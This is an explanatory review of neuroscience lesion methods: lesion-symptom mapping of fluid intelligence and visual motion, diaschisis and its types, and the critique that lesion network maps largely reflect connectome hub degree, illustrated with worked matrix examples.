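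*Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (2010) examined 80 patients with cortical lesions. Damage to each of the proposed frontal and parietal regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, but damage elsewhere did not. Eight years later, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues re-examined the same 80 patients in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, to separate the effects of damage to this network from those of damage to its neighbours.

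Woolgar and colleagues first mapped the two systems in healthy people. For the multiple-demand map, 63 volunteers remembered either four or eight locations in a grid, and the researchers recorded which points in the brain were more active when there were eight. For the language map, 220 volunteers read sentences and lists of made-up words. Each point, or voxel, on a map had a value between 0 and 1, the share of volunteers in whom it had responded. To score a patient's lesion, the researchers added up the values of all the damaged voxels and multiplied the total by the volume of one voxel. A lesion of 10 cubic centimetres, half in tissue with a value of 0.4 and half in tissue with a value of 0, would score 2 cubic centimetres.

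Few patients take an intelligence test before their stroke, so the researchers had to estimate the loss. They used data from 33 healthy people to work out how age and IQ, estimated from a reading test, predict scores on two sets of puzzles. They then predicted what each patient would have scored before the injury and subtracted that from the actual score.

| Damage, weighted by map | Change in fluid intelligence | Verbal fluency, adjusted for fluid intelligence |
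|---|---|---|
| Multiple-demand network | r = −0.30 | r = 0.17 |
| Language system | r = 0.04 | r = −0.28 |

A negative correlation means that more damage went with worse performance. Only the two negative correlations were statistically significant. Holding language damage constant barely changed the link between multiple-demand damage and fluid intelligence. That link was still modest, since a correlation of 0.30 accounts for about 9% of the variation between patients.

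Woolgar and colleagues call this pattern a double dissociation, but the evidence for one half of it is weaker. In the fluency test, people say as many words as they can that begin with a given letter, and their scores correlated with fluid intelligence (r = 0.41). The researchers removed this shared part before looking for effects of damage. If multiple-demand damage lowers fluency by lowering fluid intelligence, the adjustment would have hidden that effect. The result therefore can't show that people with multiple-demand damage keep their verbal fluency, which damage to a general-purpose component ought to lower. The finding that language damage does not lower fluid intelligence doesn't have this problem, although the study excluded patients with obvious aphasia (loss of language), who would have provided the hardest test. *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and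 the Language-Selective Brain Networks* also cites a series of other lesion studies that support this finding, in which damage to the language network impaired language and no other domain.

Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) didn't find the multiple-demand effect in a larger study, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*. They gave 227 patients and 165 healthy people 12 visual puzzles. Healthy people solved 8.7 on average, patients with damage outside the frontal lobes 8.1, those with left frontal damage 7.7 and those with right frontal damage 6.5. Among the 176 patients with usable scans, those whose lesions touched the multiple-demand network did no worse than the rest, and how much of it was damaged didn't predict their scores. They also criticised the 2010 study, in which the effect among the 44 frontal patients was no longer significant after allowing for damage outside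 the network. Only nine patients in that study had purely parietal lesions, and the correlation between damage and loss among them was −0.65, compared with −0.06 in Cipolotti's larger parietal group.

The two teams measured damage differently, which may explain part of their disagreement. Woolgar used the volume of multiple-demand tissue that a patient had lost, while Cipolotti used the percentage of the lesion that lay in the network. On Cipolotti's measure, a lesion of 2 cubic centimetres entirely inside the network scores 100%, while one of 60 cubic centimetres that destroys 20 cubic centimetres of the network scores 33%, even though it does ten times as much damage there. The comparison between patients with and without network damage was also lopsided, because only 23 of the 176 patients had lesions that missed the network. When the researchers tested each part of the network separately,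 damage to a part in the right frontal lobe did predict worse scores. Cipolotti and colleagues say that their results don't rule out the multiple-demand account. There is good evidence that the right frontal lobe is involved, but the evidence that the whole network acts as one general-purpose component is much less secure.

Measuring fluid intelligence can also help to sort other deficits into general and specific ones. If a patient does badly on a test, researchers can check whether the score is worse than the patient's fluid intelligence would predict. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* summarises several such studies in patients with frontal lesions, Parkinson's disease and frontotemporal dementia. On some classic tests of planning and control, patients no longer differed from healthy people once the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence.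 One of these tests, on which Hwang's thalamic patients had done worst, involves connecting numbers and letters in alternating order. Deficits in multitasking remained after the adjustment, which suggests a more specific loss.

Adjusting for fluid intelligence eliminated the verbal fluency deficit in those studies, but in *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, frontal patients were still clearly worse at verbal fluency after the same adjustment. The remaining deficit may be less specific than it seems, because a short puzzle test measures fluid intelligence with some error, so adjusting for it removes only part of a general loss.

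### Lesion-symptom mapping

Woolgar and colleagues began with regions they already had in mind. In voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping, researchers search the whole brain for places where damage goes with a poor score. The usual steps are these:

1. They trace each patient's lesion on a scan and warp the scan to fit a standard brain, so that the same voxel means roughly the same place in everyone.
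2. At each voxel they divide the patients into those with damage there and those without, and compare the two groups' scores on one task.
3. They leave out voxels that too few patients have damaged, often fewer than 5% of the sample.
4. They correct for the many thousands of comparisons. One way is to shuffle the scores among the patients thousands of times and note the strongest association anywhere in the brain each time. A real association counts only if it beats 95% of these.

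Some researchers use whole atlas regions instead of voxels, which reduces the number of comparisons and groups lesions that hit different parts of the same region. Either way, each map covers only one task, or one column of the table. Sites X and Y would both appear on the map for task A, and only maps for tasks B and C would distinguish them.

Lesion size is a confound. Only large strokes reach a voxel at the far edge of an artery's territory. Patients with damage there will do badly on almost any task because they have lost so much other tissue, so the voxel will look like a general-purpose component. Researchers therefore usually remove the part of the scores, and sometimes of the lesion data, that lesion volume can predict. But large lesions are also more likely to hit the regions a task depends on, so the correction removes some of the true effect.

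The layout of the blood vessels is harder to correct for. A stroke destroys the tissue that a blocked artery supplies, so certain voxels are nearly always damaged together. Suppose a task needs two regions, P and R, with an unrelated region Q between them. One artery feeds P and Q, and another feeds Q and R. Twenty patients have a stroke in the first artery, twenty in the second, and twenty somewhere else. All forty patients with damage to Q fail the task, and all twenty with an intact Q pass. The association is weaker for P, because twenty of the forty patients with an intact P also fail, and the same is true for R. The map will therefore peak at Q, which plays no part in the task, and adding more patients with the same kinds of stroke would only make the error look more certain.

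Yee-Haur Mah and colleagues examined the scans of 581 stroke patients in 2014 and concluded that real lesions have enough of this structure to shift the sites on conventional maps away from their true positions. The size of the shift depends on where the true site is, so nobody can correct old maps. Cipolotti and colleagues, who share a senior author with that study, tried to separate the two influences with a statistical model that has one layer for voxels damaged together and another for voxels linked to poor scores. They tested it on invented deficits whose locations they had chosen, and it recovered those locations better than voxel-based mapping did. They also included patients with tumours as well as strokes, because tumours don't follow the arteries.

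A model that predicts patients' language scores well may still be poor at locating the brain regions those scores depend on. In *Critical Network Lesion-Symptom Mapping*, Walker, Kurteff and colleagues (2026) used the real lesions of 109 stroke patients to simulate language scores that depended on two known regions. When the scores included realistic noise, the model that predicted them best was never the one that best identified the two regions.

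Real patients also seldom produce rows as clean as Y and Z. Maurizio Corbetta and colleagues reported in 2015 that a few clusters of deficits, each covering several functions, accounted for much of the variation among a large group of people with a first stroke. These correlated deficits are weak evidence for a shared, general-purpose component, because most of the damage was below the cortex, and cut white matter contributed to the deficits and to the correlations between them.

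### The dispute over area MT

Textbooks link area MT, also called V5, a small region towards the back of the brain, to the perception of motion, and area V4 to colour. Part of the evidence is a patient, LM, who lost the ability to see movement after damage to both hemispheres. Lucia Vaina also described a double dissociation, in which one patient had trouble with colour and form but saw motion normally, and another had the opposite pattern.

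Lugtmeijer, Sobolewska and colleagues (2025), in *Visual feature processing in a large stroke cohort*, looked for the same link in 307 Dutch stroke patients. They tested the two halves of the visual field separately, because a patient with damage on one side can otherwise compensate by moving the eyes. The eight tests covered colour, shape, location, orientation, contrast, glossiness, texture and motion. In the motion test, patients judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting up or down. As a check on the method, the researchers also mapped blind areas in the visual field, which were strongly associated with damage to the primary visual cortex, as expected. But none of the eight features was significantly associated with damage to any region. The researchers took this as evidence against specialised modules for colour and motion.

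Griffis and Boes (2025), in *Lack of statistical significance is not evidence against modularity*, objected in the same journal, *Brain*. According to the reply to them, they doubted that the study had enough statistical power, noted that the maps contained associations below the threshold, and recommended testing V4 and MT directly instead of searching the whole brain. Lugtmeijer, de Haan and Scholte (2025), in *Reply*, answered with data from individual patients. Only four of the nine with damage to MT had a motion deficit, and 84% of the 25 patients with motion deficits had no damage to MT. They argued that if MT were essential for seeing motion, nearly everyone with damage there should have a deficit. They also rejected a test limited to V4 and MT because it would have missed the strongest associations, which were at the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes for motion and in a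 region near the hippocampus for colour.

The original study had usable motion scores for 113 patients. If those included the nine with MT damage, the full count is as follows.

| | Motion deficit | No motion deficit | Share with a deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT damaged | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| MT intact | 21 | 83 | 20% |

So deficits were about twice as common with MT damage as without it. If MT made no difference, we would expect about two of the nine to have a deficit, and four or more would turn up by chance roughly one time in nine. These numbers are too small to show whether MT matters. Griffis and Boes are right about this, and Lugtmeijer and colleagues had said in their first paper that they had too few patients with MT lesions to draw reliable conclusions about motion. In their reply, they point out that earlier claims about MT rested on single patients. But one patient can be enough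 to show that a selective loss is possible, whereas showing that a lesion has no effect requires many patients with that lesion.

The 84% figure doesn't show whether MT is specific to motion. It comes from reading down the motion column, where many lesions can appear if seeing motion takes several steps. *The role of human ventral visual cortex in motion perception*, for example, also implicates the underside of the right hemisphere. This counts against the view that MT alone handles motion, but not against the claim that MT is specific to motion. To test specificity, we would have to read along the row to see whether the nine patients could still see colour and shape, which neither figure measures.

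It is more troublesome for the standard view that five of nine patients could still see motion. Defenders can answer that the lesions were incomplete or that other pathways took over, but Lugtmeijer, de Haan and Scholte object that such answers would protect the theory from almost any result. There is separate evidence that MT damage impairs vision. In *Voxel-Based Lesion–Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia*, Willis, Hameed and colleagues (2025) measured what 39 people could still detect in the part of the visual field they had lost. Damage to MT severely reduced performance on all three tests, and motion detection most of all. However, these people had already lost their main visual pathway, so they may have depended on MT more than other people do. Because the damage affected all three tests, MT also looks less specific to motion than the textbooks suggest.

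In *Beyond binding*, Scholte and de Haan (2026) now describe their position as "specialization without segregation". When they mapped the regions that each stroke lesion had probably disconnected, rather than those it had destroyed, two regions did narrowly reach significance for motion. Lugtmeijer and colleagues accept that damage to MT's connections, or to areas that relay its signals, could explain motion deficits in people whose MT is intact. If a distant lesion cut off or disturbed MT, the area would be of little use to the patient, but a map of destroyed tissue would still count it as healthy.

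## Diaschisis, or loss of function far from the injury

Diaschisis is a change of function in an intact region caused by damage elsewhere. For example, a distant lesion could change how an undamaged MT functions by cutting off its input. Diaschisis makes lesions harder to interpret because the damaged region may only have supplied input to another region that performs the task.

### Von Monakow's four conditions

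Constantin von Monakow, a neurologist in Zurich, introduced the word in 1902 and gave his fullest definition in 1914. Carrera and Tononi (2014), in *Diaschisis*, divide that definition into four conditions:

1. There is a focal lesion, meaning damage confined to one place.
2. A distant region loses its excitability and comes to a "functional standstill".
3. The lesion has interrupted the connections between the two places.
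4. The effect shows in the patient's symptoms and weakens over time.

The third condition separates diaschisis from swelling, pressure and disturbed blood flow, which can also affect distant tissue. Finger, Koehler and Jagella (2004) report in *The Monakow Concept of Diaschisis* that von Monakow thought these disturbances have broad effects, for example on breathing, pulse and consciousness, whereas diaschisis affects only the areas where the severed fibres used to end.

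Diaschisis seemed to solve the old puzzle of why some right-handed people lose their speech for a while after damage to the right hemisphere, even though right-handed people usually depend on the left for speech. Von Monakow proposed that the injury had depressed the function of the matching area on the left. A doctor who examined such a patient in the first days might have concluded that the right hemisphere produces speech.

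Von Monakow therefore argued that finding where damage causes a symptom is not the same as finding where the brain carries out the function. He advised drawing conclusions only from symptoms that remain after diaschisis has worn off. He warned that even these could mislead, because distant regions would still lack some of their usual connections.

The difficulty remains even with a double dissociation. If one lesion depresses a distant region that handles task A, and another depresses a distant region that handles task B, the patients' scores could look exactly as they would if the lesions had destroyed those two regions. Similarly, a lesion that depresses many specialised regions at once will impair many tasks. The damaged part would still count as a general-purpose component, even though other regions perform those tasks.

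Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure (2022), in *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis*, describe a likely mechanism. Nearly all long-range fibres in the human cortex excite the cells they reach, so a lesion deprives distant cells of excitation. Those cells may then slowly adjust their remaining connections until excitation and inhibition balance again. After a stroke in rats, excitability rises even in the opposite hemisphere. In human patients, a similar rise was associated with better recovery of movement. In a language model, later parts sometimes compensate for an ablated part within the same run, without any change to the weights.

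### Four types

Carrera and Tononi divide diaschisis into types by what researchers measure. They count a distant change as diaschisis only if the lesion causes it directly, and they expect it to correlate with behaviour and return towards normal.

Diaschisis at rest is a local drop in energy use in an intact brain region while the patient is doing nothing. Researchers usually measure it with positron emission tomography (PET), which uses a radioactive tracer to measure how much glucose or oxygen the tissue consumes. One patient had severe memory loss after a small stroke in the left thalamus, and the scan showed reduced glucose use in the posterior cingulate cortex, an undamaged region on the brain's midline. Other patients, who had strokes in both halves of the thalamus, became apathetic and stopped doing things spontaneously, much like people with direct damage to the middle of the frontal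 lobe, and they had low blood flow in that part of the lobe.

Most of this evidence comes from single cases and small groups, but it suggests that the broad deficits in Hwang and colleagues' thalamic patients may have arisen partly in several cortical regions that had lost input from the thalamus. This would fit the finding that the critical sites were rich in cells with diffuse connections to the cortex.

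Functional diaschisis is an abnormal response in a region far from the injury when a task or stimulus should activate that region. In one patient with damage to the left putamen, a structure deep in the brain that helps control movement, the right side of the cerebellum had normal activity at rest but responded too weakly when the patient moved the right hand. The response can also be too strong, because some lesions remove an inhibiting influence. After a stroke on one side of the brain, the motor cortex on the other side is often overactive at first when the patient moves the affected hand.

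In 2001 Cathy Price and colleagues described a subtype of diaschisis that depends on the task. They scanned four patients with damage to Broca's area, a language region in the left frontal lobe. An intact region in the lower temporal lobe responded weakly when the patients read, but in one of them it became active during a task about the meanings of words. The region could still work when it received input from outside the damaged area. A researcher who had scanned only the reading task could easily have thought the region had stopped working.

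Connectional diaschisis is a change in the coupling between two regions that both lie away from the lesion. In 11 patients with right-sided strokes, activity in the left and right posterior parietal cortex no longer rose and fell together as it normally does. Patients with a weaker correlation had worse attention. The correlation later returned to normal.

Connectomal diaschisis is a change in the organisation of the whole network. Researchers assess it with measures such as modularity, which they compute from a complete matrix of connections. Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure describe a study by Joshua Siegel and colleagues in which modularity was low two weeks after a stroke and had partly recovered at three months and one year. Modularity recovered more in patients who regained attention and language than in those who did not, but its recovery was not related to recovery of movement or vision.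 The low modularity that Gratton and colleagues found after damage to connectors may also be connectomal diaschisis, though they did not follow their patients over time.

### Crossed cerebellar diaschisis

In the best-documented form of diaschisis, damage to the cerebral cortex impairs the cerebellum, which lies at the back of the brain and helps coordinate movement. Fibres from the cortex excite cells in the pons, part of the brainstem, and those cells send fibres across the midline into the opposite half of the cerebellum. A stroke in the left hemisphere can therefore deprive the right half of the cerebellum of excitation.

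Jean-Claude Baron and colleagues used PET to describe the effect in stroke patients in 1981. Blood flow and energy use were low in the half of the cerebellum opposite the stroke. Different arteries supply the cerebellum and most of the cortex, so the blocked vessel could not easily explain the drop.

Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* (Jia, Sheng and Naeije, 2025) pooled 61 studies and estimated that it occurs in 49% of patients, but individual studies ranged from 16% to 91%. The type of scan accounts for some of this variation. For all forms of diaschisis together, one kind of magnetic resonance scan detected it in 67% of patients and another in only 28%. This gap makes it hard to treat "has diaschisis" as a plain fact about a patient.

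*Crossed cerebellar diaschisis on CT perfusion in large vessel occlusion stroke* (Naccarato, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) found the effect in 216 of 256 patients (84%), all of whom had a blocked large artery and were scanned within a day. The researchers judged the scans by eye and counted an abnormality on any one of several blood-flow maps, which may have raised the figure. An earlier study using the same kind of scan found cerebellar abnormalities in 12.5% of a comparison group without this kind of stroke.

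Three months later, 37% of the patients with the cerebellar effect could live independently, compared with 55% of those without it. But the patients with the effect were also older and had larger areas of poor blood flow in the cerebrum. Once Naccarato and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the effect no longer predicted the outcome overall. It did so only among patients who had improved little in hospital, and the evidence for this is weak. It comes from one of several subgroup analyses, with an odds ratio of 1.16 (1 would mean no association) and a p-value of 0.042.

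In older work, Carrera and Tononi also found no definite symptom linked to crossed cerebellar diaschisis in humans, other primates or rodents, so the textbook example does not clearly meet their own requirement that diaschisis should correlate with behaviour. They suggest that the pathway may be an evolutionary relic with little influence on behaviour. Alternatively, the symptoms may exist but be hard to see, because the right half of the cerebellum helps to control the right side of the body, which a stroke in the left hemisphere has often already weakened.

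A large and repeatable change in a distant region need not explain a patient's deficit. When a lesion in one part of the cortex changes distant parts of the cortex, those changes have also shown no convincing link with symptoms, unlike the cortical changes that follow damage to the thalamus. Nobody knows why, but Carrera and Tononi guess that some thalamic fibres spread through many layers of the cortex and so disturb it more than the narrower connections between cortical areas do.

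### Lesion location against disrupted connectivity

If distant effects matter, a scan of a patient's network should predict some deficits better than a map of the damage. Siegel, Ramsey and colleagues tested this in 132 patients in *Disruptions of network connectivity predict impairment in multiple behavioral domains after stroke* (2016). They mapped each patient's lesion, measured how activity in different brain regions correlated at rest, and tested six abilities. They then trained statistical models to predict each patient's scores from either the lesion or the correlations.

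| Ability | Better predictor |
|---|---|
| Visual memory | Connectivity |
| Verbal memory | Connectivity |
| Vision | Lesion location |
| Movement | Lesion location |
| Attention | Both predicted it well |
| Language | Both predicted it well |

The split makes anatomical sense. Signals for vision and movement travel through a few narrow pathways that little else can replace, so the outcome depends on whether the lesion hit those pathways. Memory draws on regions spread across the brain, and lesions in many places can disturb them.

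Siegel and colleagues also found a general pattern in which activity in the two hemispheres became less correlated and networks within one hemisphere became less distinct from one another. Patients in whom this pattern was stronger did worse in several domains, while disruptions of particular networks predicted particular deficits. In *Dissociated functional connectivity profiles for motor and attention deficits in acute right-hemisphere stroke*, Baldassarre, Ramsey and colleagues similarly linked movement deficits to the motor network and attention deficits to the dorsal attention network in 44 patients. So disrupted connectivity can be general or specific, just as deficits can. *Latent dimension linking functional connectivity with post-stroke deficits across multiple domains* (2025) also reported a general relationship, linking one pattern of connectivity to deficits across several cognitive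 domains in 81 patients two weeks after a stroke.

The memory result does not prove that diaschisis causes memory loss. The lesion causes the disruption, so the two predictors are not independent. Lesions also vary so much that few patients share damage at any one point, which makes it hard for a model to learn from lesion location. Every patient, however, has a value for every connection. Lesion maps may predict better when researchers use them to estimate which fibres were cut. *Post-stroke outcome prediction based on lesion-derived features* reports that lesion location and volume have explained 10% to 35% of the variation in performance, and estimated disconnection 16% to 58%. These ranges overlap and come from different studies, so they are only weak evidence that estimated disconnection predicts better.

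### Telling diaschisis from a direct contribution

When damage to a hub impairs many tasks, the tasks may need something that the hub itself computes, or the hub may only have kept other regions active. One way to find out is to see whether the abilities return over time. If an ability returns while the lesion stays the same size, the destroyed tissue can't have been indispensable to it. A deficit that lasts for years is more likely to reflect a direct contribution. This counts somewhat in favour of the hub studies from Iowa, whose patients had stable lesions.

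But recovery has several possible causes. Another region may have taken over the work, and Carrera and Tononi think such reorganisation probably begins at once or very soon after the injury. Swelling and disturbed blood flow also subside in the same period. A lasting deficit doesn't rule out diaschisis either. Von Monakow allowed for a permanent form, and Teuber, who proposed the double dissociation, objected that this spoiled the theory. If diaschisis can be permanent, it is compatible with both recovery and the lack of recovery. The imaging evidence suggests that the effect can persist, since studies using one common type of scan found it in 50% of patients during the first week and in 58% later. These were mostly different patients, though, so the figures don't show how it changes in any one person.

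Researchers can also look for regions with depressed activity in the patient's own brain. If every intact region that the task needs is working normally and the patient still fails, it becomes more plausible that the damaged region contributes directly to the task. But whether a region appears to work normally depends on the measurement. The patient with the damaged putamen would have looked normal on a scan at rest, and Price's patients showed that even a scan during one task can give the wrong impression of how a region responds during another. In four patients with left frontal strokes, regions with low blood flow at rest responded normally during a task. A weak response may also result from the deficit, because someone who can't read won't activate the reading regions in the usual way.

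Stimulating the intact region is the closest thing to an experimental test. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) sends magnetic pulses through the skull to make the cortex beneath more or less excitable. If TMS restored activity in a depressed region and the ability came back, the lesion could not have destroyed the mechanism for that ability. Several groups have tried a version of this after strokes that affect movement, by suppressing the overactive motor cortex on the undamaged side. Carrera and Tononi describe the results as conflicting, with no clear benefit for patients.

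If stimulation fails to restore function, the result is hard to interpret, because the pulses may have been too weak, too late or aimed at the wrong place. They can also spread to neighbouring areas. A success would be ambiguous too, since the stimulation might have helped a substitute region take over instead of reviving the original one. In animals, researchers can use light to silence a group of cells for a few seconds and then let them fire again. This leaves little time for swelling or slow reorganisation, but it doesn't exclude diaschisis, because distant regions lose input from those cells immediately.

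### What connectivity from healthy people leaves out

These problems are even harder for lesion network mapping, which looks up the connections of each lesion site in scans of healthy people. Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that the method has been under dispute since January 2026. Most of the argument concerns whether its maps are specific, but *Considering biological limitations of lesion network mapping*, a comment in *Nature Neuroscience* from May 2026, argues on biological grounds that connections measured in healthy people miss the remote and non-linear changes that follow an injury.

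A normative connectome gives the same map for a lesion two days after a stroke and two years after it, even if the patient has recovered in between. Adding up the normal connections of the damaged sites can also mislead when effects are non-linear. If two pathways carry the same signal to a region and either one is enough, cutting one has no effect, but cutting both silences the region, so the sum will overestimate the harm from cutting only one. Correlations between healthy regions also don't show whether one excites or inhibits the other.

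If diaschisis follows the brain's wiring, connectivity data from healthy people can still help identify the regions at risk. Jia and colleagues conclude that it mostly does, although they infer this largely from the weak influence of age and stroke severity. But knowing which regions are at risk is not enough to explain a symptom. For example, a good map of healthy connections would link the left motor cortex to the right half of the cerebellum. After an injury to that cortex, a scan might well confirm that activity in the right cerebellum had dropped, but it wouldn't show that the drop had impaired anything the patient does.

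## How lesion network mapping works and why its maps look alike

Some symptoms have no single site in the brain. People can lose consciousness, for example, after damage to many parts of the cortex. In *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* (2020), researchers compared the locations of such lesions and found no region reliably associated with losing consciousness. They then looked up the normal connections of each damaged site. Damage was most likely to cause a loss of consciousness at sites whose activity was linked to that of the back of the brainstem, which keeps people awake.

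Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues introduced lesion network mapping (LNM) in 2015. They proposed that lesions in different places cause the same symptom when they disturb the same network. The symptom would then come from an intact region, as in diaschisis. One of their test cases was peduncular hallucinosis, in which people have vivid visual hallucinations after damage deep in the brain, outside the visual cortex. Another was aphasia, where the lesions shared a connection to the left inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area.

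By January 2026 researchers had published more than 200 studies using lesion network mapping, and at least seven clinical trials relied on its maps, according to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*. Martijn van den Heuvel, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, had tried the method on schizophrenia in December 2024 and noticed that a published map for psychosis looked like the maps for addiction and depression. He kept finding the same regions in other papers, including in maps for migraine, insomnia and vertigo. In *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2026), van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues argued that the similarity comes from the method, not the disorders.

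### From scattered lesions to one map

Scans of a patient can't show what the destroyed tissue used to be connected to, so LNM takes the connections from a normative connectome. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (2026) followed the usual procedure. The researchers placed the outlines of 61 lesions on a standard brain and used scans of 1,000 healthy young adults at rest. For each lesion and each healthy person, they averaged the activity of the tissue inside the outline and correlated it with the activity of every other voxel. They then combined the 1,000 maps for each lesion into one by calculating a t-score at each voxel, which is the average correlation divided by its standard error.

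They then treated a voxel as connected to the lesion only if its t-score was above 9 or below −9. Finally, they overlaid the 61 yes-or-no maps and counted how many lesions were connected to each voxel. Many studies include a voxel in the symptom's network if at least 75% of the lesions are connected to it.

A 2023 review, *Functional and structural lesion network mapping in neurological and psychiatric disorders*, lists a study of 53 people with amnesia in which over 95% of the lesion sites were connected to a single location in the hippocampus. A percentage like this means little until we know how many lesions that don't cause amnesia are connected to the same location.

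With 1,000 healthy people, even a weak correlation can count as a connection. If the correlation between two places in the brain varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average correlation of 0.045 is enough for a t-score above 7, another common threshold. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation in activity. When van den Heuvel and colleagues ran 50 artificial lesions through standard software, an average of 64% of voxels passed the t-score threshold of 7.

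### Adding up the rows of one table

Van den Heuvel and colleagues showed that the procedure reduces to a short calculation. They divided the brain into about 1,000 regions and replaced the 1,000 healthy people's data with a single matrix of average correlations, C. They put the lesions in a second matrix, M, with one row for each patient and one column for each region. An entry of M is 1 if the patient's lesion is in that region and 0 if it isn't. If a lesion covers several regions, they share the 1 equally. Multiplying M by C picks out the row of C for each patient's damaged region, or the average of several rows. Adding these rows together gives the final map:

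LNM = Σ (M × C).

The short version took under 10 seconds to process 50 lesions, while the standard software took 10 to 12 hours. Their maps were almost the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 across 100 real and 100 artificial lesions.

A brain with five regions is enough to show the consequence. Suppose C contains these correlations, with zeros on the diagonal.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
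| **1** | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **2** | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **3** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **4** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **5** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

One disorder comes from lesions in regions 1 and 3, so its map is the sum of rows 1 and 3. Another comes from lesions in regions 4 and 5, so its map is the sum of rows 4 and 5.

| Lesions | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Region 5 |
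|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 and 3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| In 4 and 5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| In all five | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The two disorders share no lesion sites, yet their maps correlate at exactly 1, and both peak at region 2, which no lesion touched. The bottom row sums the whole of C to give each region's degree, and both maps correlate with degree at 0.99. We can be sure only that region 2 is a hub, but a researcher could easily conclude that it causes both disorders.

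We can also separate what all disorders share from what differs between them. Let n_i be the number of lesions in region i, and let n be the average number of lesions per region. The value of the map at region r is then

n × degree_r + Σ (n_i − n) × C_ir,

where the sum runs over all regions i. Apart from its overall size, the first term is the same for every disorder. Only the second depends on where the lesions are. In the example, n is 0.4, so the first term contributes 0.8 to the value at region 2 in both maps, out of totals of 1.1 and 0.9.

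If the lesions are spread evenly over the brain, the second term disappears and the map is just a map of degree. If they cluster, the second term can be large, and the map will look more like the module that contains the lesions. The algebra alone doesn't prove that LNM maps are unspecific, because it doesn't determine how large the second term is in real studies. In van den Heuvel's simulations, maps from at least 10 scattered lesions had a correlation with degree of more than 0.44. For maps from 20 to 25 lesions, a typical number for these studies, the correlation was more than 0.62. A correlation of 0.62 is substantial, but it means that degree accounts for only 38% of the variation in a map.

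Thresholds make the calculation non-linear, but they also favour hubs. In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that a hub will be connected to a large share of lesions wherever they are, so a single cut-off for the whole brain includes hubs too easily and excludes other regions. Suppose a hub passes the t-score threshold for 80% of possible lesion sites, and an ordinary region for 30%. If 20 lesions fall at random, the hub will be connected to at least 75% of them about four times in five, and the ordinary region less than once in 20,000 times.

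### Weighting the maps by symptoms

In about 16% of the studies that van den Heuvel and colleagues reviewed, researchers didn't simply add the patients' maps together. At each voxel, they correlated the strength of its connection to each patient's lesion with the severity of that patient's symptoms. Another 11% compared groups of patients with different levels of symptoms. In this symptom-weighted variant, the result is proportional (apart from a scaling at each voxel) to

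sv × (M × C),

where sv is the list of symptom scores, standardised so that their average is zero.

Suppose four patients have lesions in regions 1, 3, 4 and 5 of the small brain. The first two have severe symptoms, scored +1, and the other two have mild symptoms, scored −1. The connections of the four lesions to region 2 are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, which correlate with the scores at 0.71. At all the other regions the correlation is zero. The map again peaks at region 2, but this time for a better reason, because the sites that cause severe symptoms are on average more strongly connected to it. If the patients with lesions in regions 1 and 4 had the severe symptoms instead, the correlation at region 2 would be zero and the peaks would lie elsewhere.

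The weighting helps because standardised scores add up to zero, so anything all the patients' maps share cancels out. The argument from degree is therefore weaker against this variant. Van den Heuvel and colleagues object instead that a few broad patterns account for most of the variation in C, so any weighting of its rows will mostly produce a mixture of those patterns. The strongest pattern, the first principal component, correlates with degree at 0.82.

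Published symptom-weighted maps fit this account fairly well. The maps for addiction, risk of depression in multiple sclerosis, and relief from anxiety and depression correlated with degree at 0.44 to 0.63. Symptom-weighted maps of this kind correlated more strongly with the first principal component, at 0.77 to 0.89.

### How alike the published maps are

To see how common the problem is, van den Heuvel and colleagues searched the literature from 2015 to 2025 and found 201 studies, covering 101 conditions, that used or discussed the method. They re-analysed 102 maps from 72 of these studies. The insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the frontal cortex appeared in up to 74% of the maps. Some unrelated conditions had very similar maps. The maps for amnesia and psychosis had a correlation of 0.80, and those for post-traumatic stress disorder and cognitive decline after deep brain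 stimulation (treatment with implanted electrodes) for Parkinson's disease had a correlation of 0.73.

The average correlation between maps was much lower, at 0.40. This average ignores the sign, so two maps count as similar even if one is the reverse of the other. A typical map had a correlation above 0.6 with 24 of the others, which is a lot for disorders that are supposed to have their own networks. But about three-quarters of the other maps were less similar than that. The Transmitter's description of the results as "nearly identical" fits the most striking examples better than the whole collection.

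The researchers then compared each map with degree. Nearby places in the brain tend to have similar values, so two smooth maps can correlate even if they are unrelated. To allow for this, they rotated the maps over the surface of the cortex thousands of times and checked how often a rotated map matched degree as well as the real one did. By this test, 78 of the 102 maps were significantly similar to degree, and by a different test, 91 were.

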